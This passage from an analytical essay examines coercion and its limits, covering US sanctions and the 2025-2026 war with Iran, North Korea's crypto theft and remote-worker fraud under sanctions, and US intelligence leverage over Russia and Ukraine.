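Suppose an Indian refinery buys Iranian oil and pays in dollars, as oil buyers usually do. The refinery's bank and the Iranian seller's bank probably hold no accounts with each other, so each relies on a correspondent, a larger bank that holds dollars for it. The refinery's correspondent in New York pays the seller's correspondent through an American clearing system. Because the payment passes through the United States, it is subject to American law even though neither the buyer nor the seller is American. The US Treasury can therefore order the New York banks to block it. In November 2008 the Treasury ended an exception that had let these banks process some Iranian payments that began and ended at non-Iranian banks abroad.

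The two banks could switch to euros, but they would still have to send each other payment instructions. Most international banks do this through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages and holds no money. In March 2012 SWIFT disconnected the Iranian banks that were under European Union sanctions. It reconnected them in 2016 and cut many of them off again in November 2018, this time under American pressure and against the wishes of European governments. A bank without SWIFT can still arrange payments by slower means, but few foreign banks are willing to use them.

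Secondary sanctions penalize third-country firms that trade with a sanctioned state, even if those firms avoid the dollar altogether. A 2010 law allowed the Treasury to close the American correspondent accounts of foreign banks that dealt with blacklisted Iranian ones. A second law, signed on the last day of 2011, extended the threat to banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank. A bank in Seoul or Mumbai then had to choose between its Iranian business and the dollar business of nearly all its other customers. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba.

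The 2011 law also let oil importers comply gradually. If a country significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil, its banks stayed exempt for another 180 days. China, India, Japan, South Korea and Turkey all bought less but kept buying, which took Iranian oil off the market slowly enough to avoid a price shock. The European Union went further, banning imports of Iranian oil from July 2012 and forbidding European insurers, who covered most of the world's tankers, to insure Iranian cargoes. From February 2013 the remaining buyers had to keep the money they owed Iran in their own countries, where Iran could spend it on little except local goods.

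Sanctions are much less likely to deter buyers that do little business in dollars, so each round has left Iran trading with firms that have less to fear from the next. When the United States ended all exemptions from its sanctions on Iranian oil in May 2019, the big refiners in India, Japan and South Korea stopped buying it. Small private refineries in China kept buying it at a discount, from tankers that disguised where their cargoes came from. *Coercing Iran* (Boot, 2026) put China's share of Iran's oil exports at 90 percent.

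### Two rounds of sanctions

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed in July 2015, allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium within limits. For fifteen years it could enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, enough for power-station fuel, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. For ten years it could run only about 5,000 centrifuges, and it also accepted intrusive inspections. American officials estimated that under these terms Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. In return, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016. American sanctions over terrorism and human rights stayed in place.

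President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Two weeks later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced twelve demands, including that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether, stop developing nuclear-capable missiles, leave Syria, and end its support for armed groups in Lebanon, Iraq, Yemen and Gaza. The administration called its policy "maximum pressure".

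| | Before the 2015 agreement | "Maximum pressure" from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| What the United States wanted | Limits on enrichment, with inspections | No enrichment, and changes to missile and regional policy |
| Oil exports, barrels a day | About 2.5 million (2011) to just over 1 million (2013) | About 2.5 million (early 2018) to under 0.5 million (2020) |
| Oil output, barrels a day | About 3.6 million to 2.7 million | About 3.8 million to 2 million |
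| Highest enrichment level | 20% before the agreement, 3.67% under it | 3.67% in 2018, 60% from April 2021 |

Iran's economy shrank by about 9 percent in the two years to March 2014, according to the US Treasury, and by more than 10 percent in the first two years of maximum pressure, according to estimates at the time. Maximum pressure therefore probably hurt Iran more than the earlier sanctions did, but Iran was much closer to a nuclear bomb by the end of it.

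The table simplifies the timing. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year after the American withdrawal and then broke them in steps. The biggest steps came in 2021, when it began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January and 60 percent in April. Both look more like retaliation than a response to lighter sanctions. Iran's parliament ordered the move to 20 percent in December 2020, while Trump was still in office, after the assassination of the country's leading nuclear scientist. The move to 60 percent came days after the April sabotage at Natanz. Supporters of maximum pressure blame the easing of pressure instead. They point out that by 2021 Trump had lost the election to Joe Biden, who wanted to revive the agreement, and that Iran's oil exports were recovering.

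Inspectors also saw less and less of Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA (2025), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reported that in June 2022 Iran had removed all the surveillance equipment installed under the agreement, and that the agency could never fully reconstruct what Iran had produced since. According to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent at the IAEA's last count. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

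### Why Iran agreed in 2015

The case for sanctions is straightforward. Iran's oil exports halved. In June 2013 Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, as president, and an interim deal followed that November.

But the United States also changed its demands. UN resolutions had demanded since 2006 that Iran suspend enrichment. In secret talks in Oman in early 2013, before Rouhani's election, American officials indicated that they might accept a limited programme. Toossi's *Beyond Maximalism* describes how Iran had offered limits long before the heavy sanctions. In 2003 it suspended enrichment under a deal with Britain, France and Germany and accepted wider inspections. It also made proposals in 2003 and 2005 that included strict, verifiable limits, but neither led to an agreement.

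Iran's nuclear programme may also have mattered. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, far more than when the UN sanctions began. These gave Iran something to trade and Washington a reason to hurry.

Iran's offers of 2003 and 2005 are hard to explain by sanctions alone, since it was willing to discuss limits on its nuclear program when it was under little economic pressure. After 2018 it was under great pressure and would not give up enrichment. This suggests that the size of the demand mattered more than the amount of pressure. Sanctions probably still helped secure the 2015 deal, because the promise to lift them was most of what Iran got in return.

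The earlier example also supports this. If the chance of punishment is 0.5, leaders give in to a demand for something worth 60 to them only if they think the chance of a further demand is 0.025 or less, so they must trust the coercer almost completely. If the demand is for something worth only 20, they give in at any chance up to 0.425. A modest demand can therefore succeed even when the target thinks a second one is quite likely, which matters here because Iran's leaders had little trust in Washington.

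The agreement also followed one of Pauly's remedies for distrust by tying a separate set of penalties to the nuclear dispute and lifting only those. The United States undid this separation when it withdrew in 2018. It reimposed the nuclear sanctions because of complaints that were largely about other issues, even though Iran was complying with the agreement.

### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott compiled the best-known record of sanctions in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They counted about a third of their cases as at least partly successful (40 of 115 in the 1990 edition). In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Robert Pape re-examined those 40 and accepted only 5 as successes. Of the other 35, he thought force had settled 18, and he found no sign in 8 that the target had given in. Another 6 were ordinary trade disputes, and 3 were too unclear to judge.

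Much of this disagreement is about when sanctions deserve credit. Hufbauer and his colleagues count sanctions as a success if they contributed to the result alongside other pressure, while Pape counts only cases that nothing else explains equally well. Iran in 2015 would presumably pass the first test but probably fail Pape's, because Israel was threatening to bomb Iran at the time and the United States had dropped its demand for a halt to enrichment.

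Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that counts of how often sanctions work miss many successes. If a government gives in when it hears the threat, nobody imposes sanctions and the case never enters the data, so the recorded cases mostly involve stubborn targets. His evidence came from American threats over trade, labour rights and the environment, where the stakes were much lower than in a dispute about nuclear weapons, so it reveals little about how many states in Iran's position gave in quietly. His argument fits the banks and refineries fairly well, because most of them stopped doing business with Iran without ever being fined, and a count of penalties would miss them too.

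In the 2007 edition, Hufbauer and his colleagues also sorted their cases by the size of the demand. Sanctions aimed at a modest policy change succeeded about half the time, compared with about three times in ten for those aimed at overthrowing a government or at some other major change. Iran's two rounds fit that pattern, but two cases could do so by chance.

### From sanctions to bombing

In the spring of 2025 the United States and Iran began new talks, in which the Americans came to insist that Iran enrich no uranium. Israel attacked Iran on June 13, two days before the next scheduled meeting. On June 22 American aircraft bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a nuclear site at Isfahan. Iran retaliated against the United States with a single missile attack on an American air base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on June 24. Ratner, Brown and colleagues (2025) noted in *Iran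 Conflict and the Strait of Hormuz* that Iran did not appear to have tried to disrupt shipping in the strait, and that it was unclear whether Iran was unwilling or unable to do so.

The bombing stopped Iran's centrifuges and also the inspections, as Iran kept the IAEA out of the damaged sites. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions under a clause in the 2015 agreement that prevented any Security Council member from vetoing their return. The currency fell again. Protests over the economy began in December and turned against the government, and the security forces killed thousands of people. On February 27, 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

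The next day the United States and Israel attacked, again while talks were under way. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) chronicles the war up to mid-September. The two countries launched thousands of missiles and air strikes, and Israel killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other senior figures. By April 7 the strikes had killed 3,636 Iranians, 1,701 of them civilians. Trump spoke of eliminating "imminent threats" but also told Iranians to "take over your government".

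American forces used AI to sift intelligence and help choose targets, which probably let them strike more targets, and sooner, than they could have with analysts alone. Even so, press reports in May cited intelligence assessments that Iran still had up to three-quarters of its mobile missile launchers. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him on March 8, no uprising followed, and the new leadership did not accept American terms.

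### The Strait of Hormuz

This time Iran did attack shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, a narrow channel off its coast that had carried about a fifth of the world's exports of oil and liquefied natural gas. The strait is a chokepoint, which one state controls and others cannot easily go around, much as New York is for dollars. Iran also threatened ships, let some tankers through and charged tolls. The price of Brent crude rose from $72 a barrel on the day before the war to $118 on March 31.

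Closing the strait was coercion in the full sense, because everyone knew who was doing it and what would end it. It was also inexpensive, since Iran needed only enough drones, mines and small boats to frighten shipowners and their insurers, and it could continue after losing most of its regular navy. Iran even profited for some weeks. Boot points out that it kept its own oil exports close to their pre-war level and sold them at the higher price, and that Trump relaxed sanctions on Iranian oil to stop prices rising further.

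A two-week ceasefire began on April 7 on condition that Iran reopen the strait, but few ships got through. The two sides met in Islamabad days later. The Americans reportedly offered some sanctions relief if Iran stopped enrichment for twenty years, surrendered all its fissile material and ended its support for armed groups abroad. The talks failed, and on April 13 the US Navy began turning back ships travelling to or from Iranian ports. Boot quoted a former Treasury official, Miad Maleki, who estimated that a fully enforced blockade would cost Iran $13 billion a month. But Boot thought that a dictatorship used to sanctions would outlast a democracy with an election coming.

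Two months later, on June 17, both presidents signed a memorandum of understanding. The United States agreed to lift the blockade and allow Iranian oil sales at once, and to release frozen Iranian funds. As part of a final deal, due within sixty days, it would end all its sanctions and help arrange $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction. Iran promised its best efforts to let commercial ships through, free of charge for sixty days. It said, as it always had, that it would not make nuclear weapons, and agreed to discuss enrichment and its stock of uranium.

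These terms were a large retreat from what the Americans had asked for in April. The strait had been open before the war, so Iran was being rewarded for giving back something it had taken since February. But the promises to end all sanctions and finance reconstruction depended on a final deal, so Iran had secured less than the text suggests.

The memorandum failed over the strait. Under its terms, Iran would discuss the waterway's "future administration" with Oman, and Iran took this to mean it could control traffic. When tankers began using a southern route close to the Omani coast, Iran attacked them. The United States struck Iran on June 26, and on July 7 it cancelled the permission for oil sales and launched much larger strikes. Trump declared the memorandum "over" the next day, and the U.S. Navy resumed the blockade on July 14. PBS's *U.S. reimposes blockade and steps up strikes* (2026)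 reported Iranian figures of at least seven soldiers killed and more than 260 people wounded across the country in that week's attacks.

The sixty days ran out on August 17 without a final deal. Iran's chief negotiator, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, declared victory, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' daily news summary. The Treasury then began a new sanctions campaign, "Operation Economic Outcast". In early September the two sides exchanged fire again, as Iran launched missiles at an American aircraft carrier and the United States attacked Iranian tankers.

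Later that month negotiators in New York discussed a deal in stages, beginning with the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz in exchange for an end to the blockade. According to MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. Iran had by then set seven conditions for talks, including an end to the war on all fronts, the release of frozen funds and an end to the blockade, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Iran Sets Seven Conditions for Talks with US to End War* (2026).

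Little had changed by early December. On December 4 a senior Iranian official called the seven conditions non-negotiable, while Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. On December 5 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told a conference in Doha that the United States could choose between diplomacy and another war and Iran was ready for either. Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026) also reported new offers from Pakistan to host talks.

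Some of the fighting had become hard to attribute or even to confirm. In September an attack closed Saudi Arabia's main overland oil pipeline, and the Saudis blamed armed groups in Iraq. In November Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that three tankers under American escort had hit mines. Euronews' *Iran orders Hormuz closed 'further day by day'* (2026) reported that the maritime information centre for the area could not confirm this. A state that carries out a gray-zone attack usually denies it, but Iran had reason to publicise the mines whether or not they existed, because it gains if shipowners believe in them.

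### Did coercion fail?

*U.S. Conflict with Iran* describes the position in September as a war of attrition, and people draw very different lessons from it.

The bleakest view is that coercing Iran does not work. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran* makes this case well. For decades the United States tried sanctions, diplomacy and threats, which required fairly little of it and did little to change Iran's course. It then turned to force, which required far more and still did not secure compliance. The Iranian government survived, its hardliners gained power, and it widened the bargaining from its nuclear programme to shipping and money. The Congressional Budget Office put the military cost to the United States at $38 billion by August 1. A think tank estimated in April that American forces had used more than half of their stock of two main types of missile interceptor. In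 November Trump's party lost control of Congress, partly because of fuel prices.

That is strong evidence against the war but weaker evidence against coercion, because so much of the war was not coercive. Killing Khamenei, for example, was not an attempt to make him meet a demand. The article also describes American policy before 2025 as deterrence, but sanctions meant to make Iran stop enrichment it had already begun are compellence by the usual definition. Those sanctions achieved part of their aim in 2015.

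Toossi blames the American demands, arguing that Iran has repeatedly been open to reciprocal deals that did not threaten the government's survival, and that pressing for more strengthened the people in Tehran most opposed to compromise. The two rounds of sanctions are his best evidence. Khamenei was supreme leader and Iran's economy suffered badly in both, and the largest difference was what Washington wanted. Haun would expect any government to refuse a concession that it thinks will bring it down, and in 2026 the Americans and Israelis were openly inviting Iranians to overthrow theirs.

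The memorandum is a problem for this view. By June the United States was asking for little up front beyond an open strait and offering a great deal in return, yet the arrangement lasted less than a month. Perhaps Iran could not comply because it no longer knew what the United States was demanding. On August 31 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the new sanctions would make Iran "want to make a deal". The next day Trump wrote that he was not trying to force Iran to the bargaining table.

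Others think the Americans eased the pressure too early. They lifted the blockade the day after the signing and allowed oil sales three days after that, before talks on uranium had begun. S&P Global's *Iran likely to delay nuclear talks, retain leverage over Hormuz* (2026) reported that experts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies warned at the time that this would remove American leverage while Iran could still disrupt the strait and drag out the nuclear talks. Iran was suffering, with inflation reaching 84 percent in August and the currency falling to a record low in September. President Masoud Pezeshkian reportedly said in August, "You cannot fight forever." The Congressional Research Service cites a former American official who expected Iran's position to weaken faster than America's.

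The United States has been running something close to a test of this idea since July, when it began a second blockade. The first lasted 66 days. By December 4 the second had lasted 143, with heavier sanctions alongside it, and Iran was calling its conditions non-negotiable. That counts against the view that a few more weeks in June would have been enough. Longer pressure might still work, and Iran's own leverage may be shrinking. CBS News reported that American forces had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out through the strait in recent months, carrying two billion barrels of oil.

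The order of events favours a different explanation, that Iran's leaders have little reason to believe a concession would make them safe. The United States left the 2015 agreement while Iran was keeping it. Talks in 2025 and again in 2026 ended with an attack on Iran. Araghchi often cites this sequence and has an obvious interest in doing so, but it is not in dispute. It also explains why even reopening the strait is hard to negotiate. Reopening it looks like a small concession, since it only restores what existed in February, but the power to close it is Iran's best protection against the next attack.

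The easiest bargain may still be for Iran to reopen the strait and the United States to lift its blockade, because both sides could reverse it. Iran could attack ships again if Washington broke its word, and the US Navy could return within days, as it did in July. Giving up uranium would be harder to reverse. In December 2015 Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, most of what it had, and it lost the sanctions relief less than three years later.

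## North Korea's turn to hacking and theft under sanctions

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 and its sixth in September 2017, whereas Iran had none when the United States bombed it. The United States has used sanctions, sabotage and diplomacy to try to make North Korea disarm, and in 2016 and 2017 the UN Security Council banned most of what the country sold abroad. North Korea kept its weapons and has since stolen billions of dollars, mostly from cryptocurrency companies. If the sanctions caused the thefts, they shifted the conflict to hacking and theft without ending it. But it is hard to establish that they did, because North Korean hackers were already robbing banks when the heaviest sanctions began.

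### What the sanctions cut off

Before 2016, UN sanctions mainly targeted weapons, luxury goods and the firms behind the nuclear programme. In March 2016, after a fourth nuclear test, the Security Council began to restrict ordinary trade. It limited exports of coal, the country's biggest earner, and in November capped them at about $400 million a year. In August 2017 it banned exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood. In September it banned textile exports and joint ventures, and told governments to stop giving North Koreans work permits. In December it banned exports of machinery, timber and farm products, limited sales of refined fuel to North Korea to 500,000 barrels a year, and gave governments two years to send North Korean workers home.

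According to KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. They stayed below $400 million through 2024, partly because North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19. These figures exclude smuggling. AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026) reports a human rights group's finding that North Korea was again exporting large amounts of banned coal and minerals through China and Russia.

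The losses seem to have mattered to Kim Jong Un. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, if the United States lifted most of the 2016 and 2017 sanctions. So the sanctions had given North Korea a reason to bargain, as sanctions had given Iran one, but President Trump wanted more than Yongbyon and the talks collapsed.

### What replaced the lost income

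In February 2016 hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its SWIFT connection to order the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out nearly $1 billion. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached the Philippines and disappeared.

Stealing cryptocurrency suits a sanctioned state better than stealing from banks, because a transfer needs no correspondent bank and is hard to reverse. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They had first broken into the computer of a developer at the company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. Bybit's managers then approved what looked on their screens like a routine transfer, which gave the hackers control of the funds.

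On October 29, 2026, hackers stole $6.36 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it within about twenty minutes. The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The sum equals 22 percent of North Korea's 2025 economic output (Lee, 2026, *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say*).

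| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Exports of goods lost between 2016 and 2018 | about $2.6 billion a year |
| Cryptocurrency theft, 2024 | at least $1.19 billion |
| Cryptocurrency theft, 2025 | more than $2 billion |
| Cryptocurrency theft, January to October 2026 | $7.4 billion, before recoveries |
| Labourers abroad, 2025 | $450–800 million |
| Support for Russia's war, since 2022 | $22 billion in total |

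The 2024 figure comes from *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of eleven governments that includes the United States, South Korea and Japan. DPRK is short for North Korea's official name. The 2025 figure comes from the US State Department, as quoted in Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency.

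Before 2026, theft did not come close to replacing the lost exports. By TRM's count, North Korea stole $5.4 billion between 2017 and 2025, an average of $600 million a year, which is less than a quarter of the annual export income it had lost. Chainalysis, a rival firm, counts over $13 billion between 2021 and 2026. The record total for 2026 would be about $1 billion without the Binance robbery.

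North Korea will not keep everything it took from Binance. By November 23 the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Two months after the Bybit theft, that exchange's chief executive said investigators had frozen less than 4 percent of the money. Much of the difference is probably due to what the hackers stole. The Bybit money was nearly all in ether, which has no issuer who can freeze it, while some of the Binance money was in stablecoins, tokens tied to the dollar whose issuers can block them. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who tracks these hackers, told Greig that the group quickly passes its takings to Chinese money launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. North Korea therefore receives less than the hackers steal, though its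 coal exports also earned less than their sale price because the coal had to be mined and shipped.

North Koreans also earn money by taking remote jobs under false names. A worker in China might apply to an American software company with a stolen identity. The company posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper plugs it in, and the worker controls it from abroad. One such helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 American companies and brought in $17 million. UN investigators estimate that these jobs bring in $250–600 million a year.

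AI tools have made this kind of fraud easier. In August 2025 Anthropic described North Koreans who used its Claude models to invent work histories, pass technical interviews and then do the work, although some could not write basic code or professional English unaided. North Korea used to spend years training such workers, which limited the size of the scheme. Evidence of AI in the big thefts is weaker. TRM analysts suspected it in April 2026. Launderers moved the Binance money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but the co-founder of Elliptic, another tracing firm, thought they had used ordinary automation with human supervision.

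Ordinary North Korean labourers also still work abroad. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that there are between 35,600 and 101,280 of them in at least 17 countries, and that their government takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages. Most are in China. Russia admits others on student visas, and some of them build military drones at a factory in Tatarstan.

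Russia's war in Ukraine has probably brought North Korea the most income. North Korea began shipping shells to Russia in large quantities in 2023 and sent more than 11,000 soldiers in late 2024. Lee gives an estimate of $22 billion without naming its source, and any such figure is rough because Russia pays partly in oil, food and military help. If the true figure is even half that, the war has earned North Korea about as much as all the thefts TRM has counted.

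### American attacks on the missile programme

The United States also tried sabotage. Reuters reported in 2015 that American agencies had tried to attack North Korea's nuclear programme with a version of Stuxnet around 2010, but failed because they could not reach the isolated computers that ran the programme. In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad of the *New York Times* reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile programme in early 2014. Their most striking evidence was the failure of the Musudan, a medium-range missile, in seven of its eight tests in 2016.

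Jeffrey Lewis, who studies North Korea's missiles, doubted that hackers were responsible. Most of the other missiles tested in those years flew properly, and the failures were mainly in new designs, which often fail anyway. The Musudan record looks suspicious only if one assumes that the missile was fairly sound. If each test had a 50 percent chance of failing without interference, seven or more failures out of eight would happen about 4 percent of the time, but if the chance was 70 percent, they would happen about a quarter of the time. Both figures assume that the tests were independent, though a single design fault could have ruined several of them.

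Whatever happened to the Musudan didn't delay North Korea for long. In 2017 it switched to missiles with a different engine, and that July it flew one that could reach part of the United States. The American government never acknowledged the attacks or tied them to a demand, so as coercion, they had the same weakness as Stuxnet.

American hackers also attacked their North Korean counterparts directly. The *Washington Post* reported that in September 2017 US Cyber Command flooded the computers of North Korea's military intelligence service with traffic to cut off its internet access. The operation was meant to be temporary. On October 1 a Russian company, TransTeleCom, began providing North Korea with a second route to the internet, in addition to the one through China.

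### Nuclear weapons and powerful friends

North Korea can rob American companies without much fear of an American attack, partly because it has nuclear weapons and partly because its artillery can reach Seoul. The artillery was part of the reason the Clinton administration held back when it considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994, twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test. Nuclear missiles have since added a danger to the United States itself. After the Binance theft, Trump said only that if North Korea was responsible, "we'll talk to them about it."

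China and Russia protect North Korea from economic pressure. Both voted for the UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017, but in May 2022 they vetoed new ones. They cannot end the earlier sanctions by themselves, because those have no end date and the United States could veto a repeal. But the UN panel of experts that investigated violations needed its mandate renewed every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal while China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April.

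That October, eleven governments set up their own team, the MSMT, to continue the work. It lacks the panel's standing, and North Korea calls it illegal and its hacking findings fabricated, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Briefs U.N. on DPRK Sanctions Evasion*. It also depends on governments that may not want to help. The MSMT found that North Korea had laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks, and that member governments had given China most of the relevant names in 2024.

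The United States could use secondary sanctions against Chinese banks that deal with North Korea, as it did against banks that dealt with Iran. In 2017 it cut off the Bank of Dandong, a small Chinese bank near the North Korean border, from the American financial system, but it left the large Chinese banks alone. Cutting off a major Chinese bank would also hurt American companies and banks, which makes the threat hard to believe.

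All this protection makes any American offer less valuable to Kim. Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Lee that the stolen money and closer ties with Russia and China give Kim less reason to compromise over his nuclear programme. In October 2026 his foreign ministry declared that sanctions would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, as The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported. His weapons have also kept improving. He paraded a new intercontinental missile in October 2025, and a South Korean official said that Russian technology may have contributed to it, according to Security Council Report's *November 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

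### Why states stay in the gray zone

In 1965 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder described what scholars now call the stability-instability paradox. If two states know that a large war would ruin them both, neither is likely to start one over a small attack. Each can therefore carry out small attacks with less fear of the consequences.

North Korea fits the paradox only loosely. It sank a South Korean warship and shelled a South Korean island in 2010, after its first two nuclear tests, but it had taken similar risks long before it had nuclear weapons. In 1968 it sent commandos to kill South Korea's president, in 1969 it shot down an American aircraft with 31 people aboard, and in 1987 its agents blew up an airliner carrying 115. The paradox may help explain why North Korea gets away with theft, but it doesn't explain the motive for stealing.

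A government may choose gray-zone attacks because it is afraid to do something worse, in which case deterrence is working. Or they may be the most efficient way to get what it wants, and it would choose them even if nobody threatened it. *The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke, Lindsay and Schram, 2024) models both possibilities. If deterrence is restraining the attacker, its attacks should be milder where the risk of war is greater, but that risk should make no difference if the attacker is choosing them for efficiency.

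A study of 82 Russian interventions between 1994 and 2018 found that Russia's attacks were less intense against members of NATO, the American-led alliance. Russia tended to use hacking and election interference where deterrence was strong, and was readier to use special forces where it was weak. The study concludes that NATO's threat explains part of Russia's restraint.

An article on E-IR, an international relations website, illustrates the pattern with three countries. Estonia, a NATO member, suffered cyber attacks in 2007. Georgia, which had only a vague promise of membership, was openly invaded in 2008. Ukraine, which the article places between the two, faced disguised troops and proxy fighters in 2014. Ukraine's ranking is debatable, since Russia annexed Crimea but never formally annexed any part of Georgia. NATO members may also differ in other ways that matter, such as how badly Russia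 wants to control them. But Russia cared a great deal about Crimea and still disguised its soldiers there, which fear of NATO explains better than a lack of interest does.

Their model also implies that better defences against gray-zone attacks can backfire, because an attacker that keeps losing at that level may choose war. In January 2022, less than six weeks before Russia invaded, *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues) argued that Ukraine's success against Russian proxies and hackers had left Russia with a choice between slow defeat and open force.

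Deterrence probably limits North Korea's violence against South Korea, but it explains the thefts less well. Hackers rob exchanges to get money, and a war would bring in none. North Korean hackers also seem to choose victims by how much money they hold and how badly they guard it, and have robbed companies in countries with and without American protection. The thefts look much more like the easiest available way to get money than a milder substitute for invasion.

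### Did pressure move the conflict?

Pressure relocates a conflict if hostile acts increase afterward, take a form the pressure did not block, and would not have happened without it. An increase alone is weak evidence, since something else might have caused it.

North Korea's cryptocurrency theft rose after the 2017 sanctions, but the market also grew, giving every thief more to steal. North Korea's share of all stolen cryptocurrency is therefore a better measure. TRM puts that share at 7 percent in 2020 and 85 percent in 2026, so the large rise came three years or more after the sanctions. Perhaps the hackers needed time to learn. The border closure of 2020 may also have pushed the government towards crimes that its people could commit online.

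The sanctions had also left cryptocurrency open as a route. The Security Council had banned coal and textile exports and joint ventures, and banks were refusing North Korean customers, but a thief could move bitcoin without anyone's approval. Remote work also remained possible because, although it broke the UN rules, an employer who believed it had hired an American had no reason to apply them.

It is harder to judge whether the thefts would have happened without sanctions. North Korean hackers disrupted South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013, and in 2014 they attacked Sony Pictures over a comedy about killing Kim. They robbed Bangladesh's central bank a month before the first of the heavy sanctions. According to MSMT, military intelligence formed its team for stealing cryptocurrency in 2016 or 2017, after other units had succeeded in robbing banks. That suggests the thefts grew partly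 because they worked. North Korea had also been selling drugs and forging American banknotes for decades. But it was already under lighter sanctions when it robbed the bank, so the robbery doesn't show what it would have done under none.

Iran and Cuba, though only rough comparisons, have also been under severe American sanctions, and neither has stolen cryptocurrency on anything like North Korea's scale. Iran had oil to smuggle, which may have made large-scale theft less attractive. North Korea had little that was as valuable, but it did have trained hackers, whom a country cannot train quickly in response to sanctions.

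Sanctions may have encouraged theft by leaving North Korea with less to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that its leaders saw a 20 percent chance that a year of large thefts would cost them a year's legal exports. When exports were worth $2.8 billion, the expected loss was $560 million, so theft would pay only if it brought in more than that. With exports at $240 million, the threshold fell to $48 million. Chainalysis's earlier counts put thefts at roughly $270–520 million a year from 2018 to 2021. Under the assumed odds, thefts of that size would have paid only after the sanctions.

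Lost export income isn't needed to explain the later thefts, since more than $1 billion a year would have been worth the risk even with exports intact. The thefts also grew as the pressure weakened, when they should have fallen if lost income were still driving them. Russia began buying North Korean shells in 2023, the UN panel closed in 2024 and the coal trade recovered, yet North Korea stole record amounts in 2025 and 2026.

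Overseas labor is the clearest case of relocation, and the least violent. Many North Koreans worked abroad openly before 2017, and some of those who now work abroad as fake students or under stolen names would presumably still be working openly if the Security Council had allowed it. The arms sales to Russia are the weakest case. North Korea sold missiles to Iran and Syria long before 2016, and the new sales depended on Russia's war, which the sanctions on North Korea did not cause. Theft falls between the two. Sanctions probably made it start earlier and grow faster, but it would now be profitable without them.

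Lifting the sanctions would therefore be unlikely to stop the theft. If exports returned to $2.8 billion a year, it would make sense for North Korea's leaders to give up stealing $2 billion a year only if they saw a more than 70 percent chance of losing those exports again by continuing to steal.

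## Intelligence as leverage over Russia and Ukraine

A state can use an advantage in intelligence collection to pressure other governments. In the winter of 2021–22, the United States published parts of Russia's plan to invade Ukraine and threatened sanctions, but Russia invaded anyway. In March 2025, the United States stopped sharing much of its military intelligence with Ukraine, and about a week later Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

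### The exposure of Russia's invasion plan

By October 2021, American analysts had satellite images of Russian troops massing near Ukraine, along with intercepted communications. They thought President Vladimir Putin was planning an attack on several fronts, aimed at Kyiv. In early November, President Biden sent his CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow with a warning. Putin would speak to Burns only by phone. According to Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), Putin ignored the warning and complained about an American warship whose missiles could reach him in minutes.

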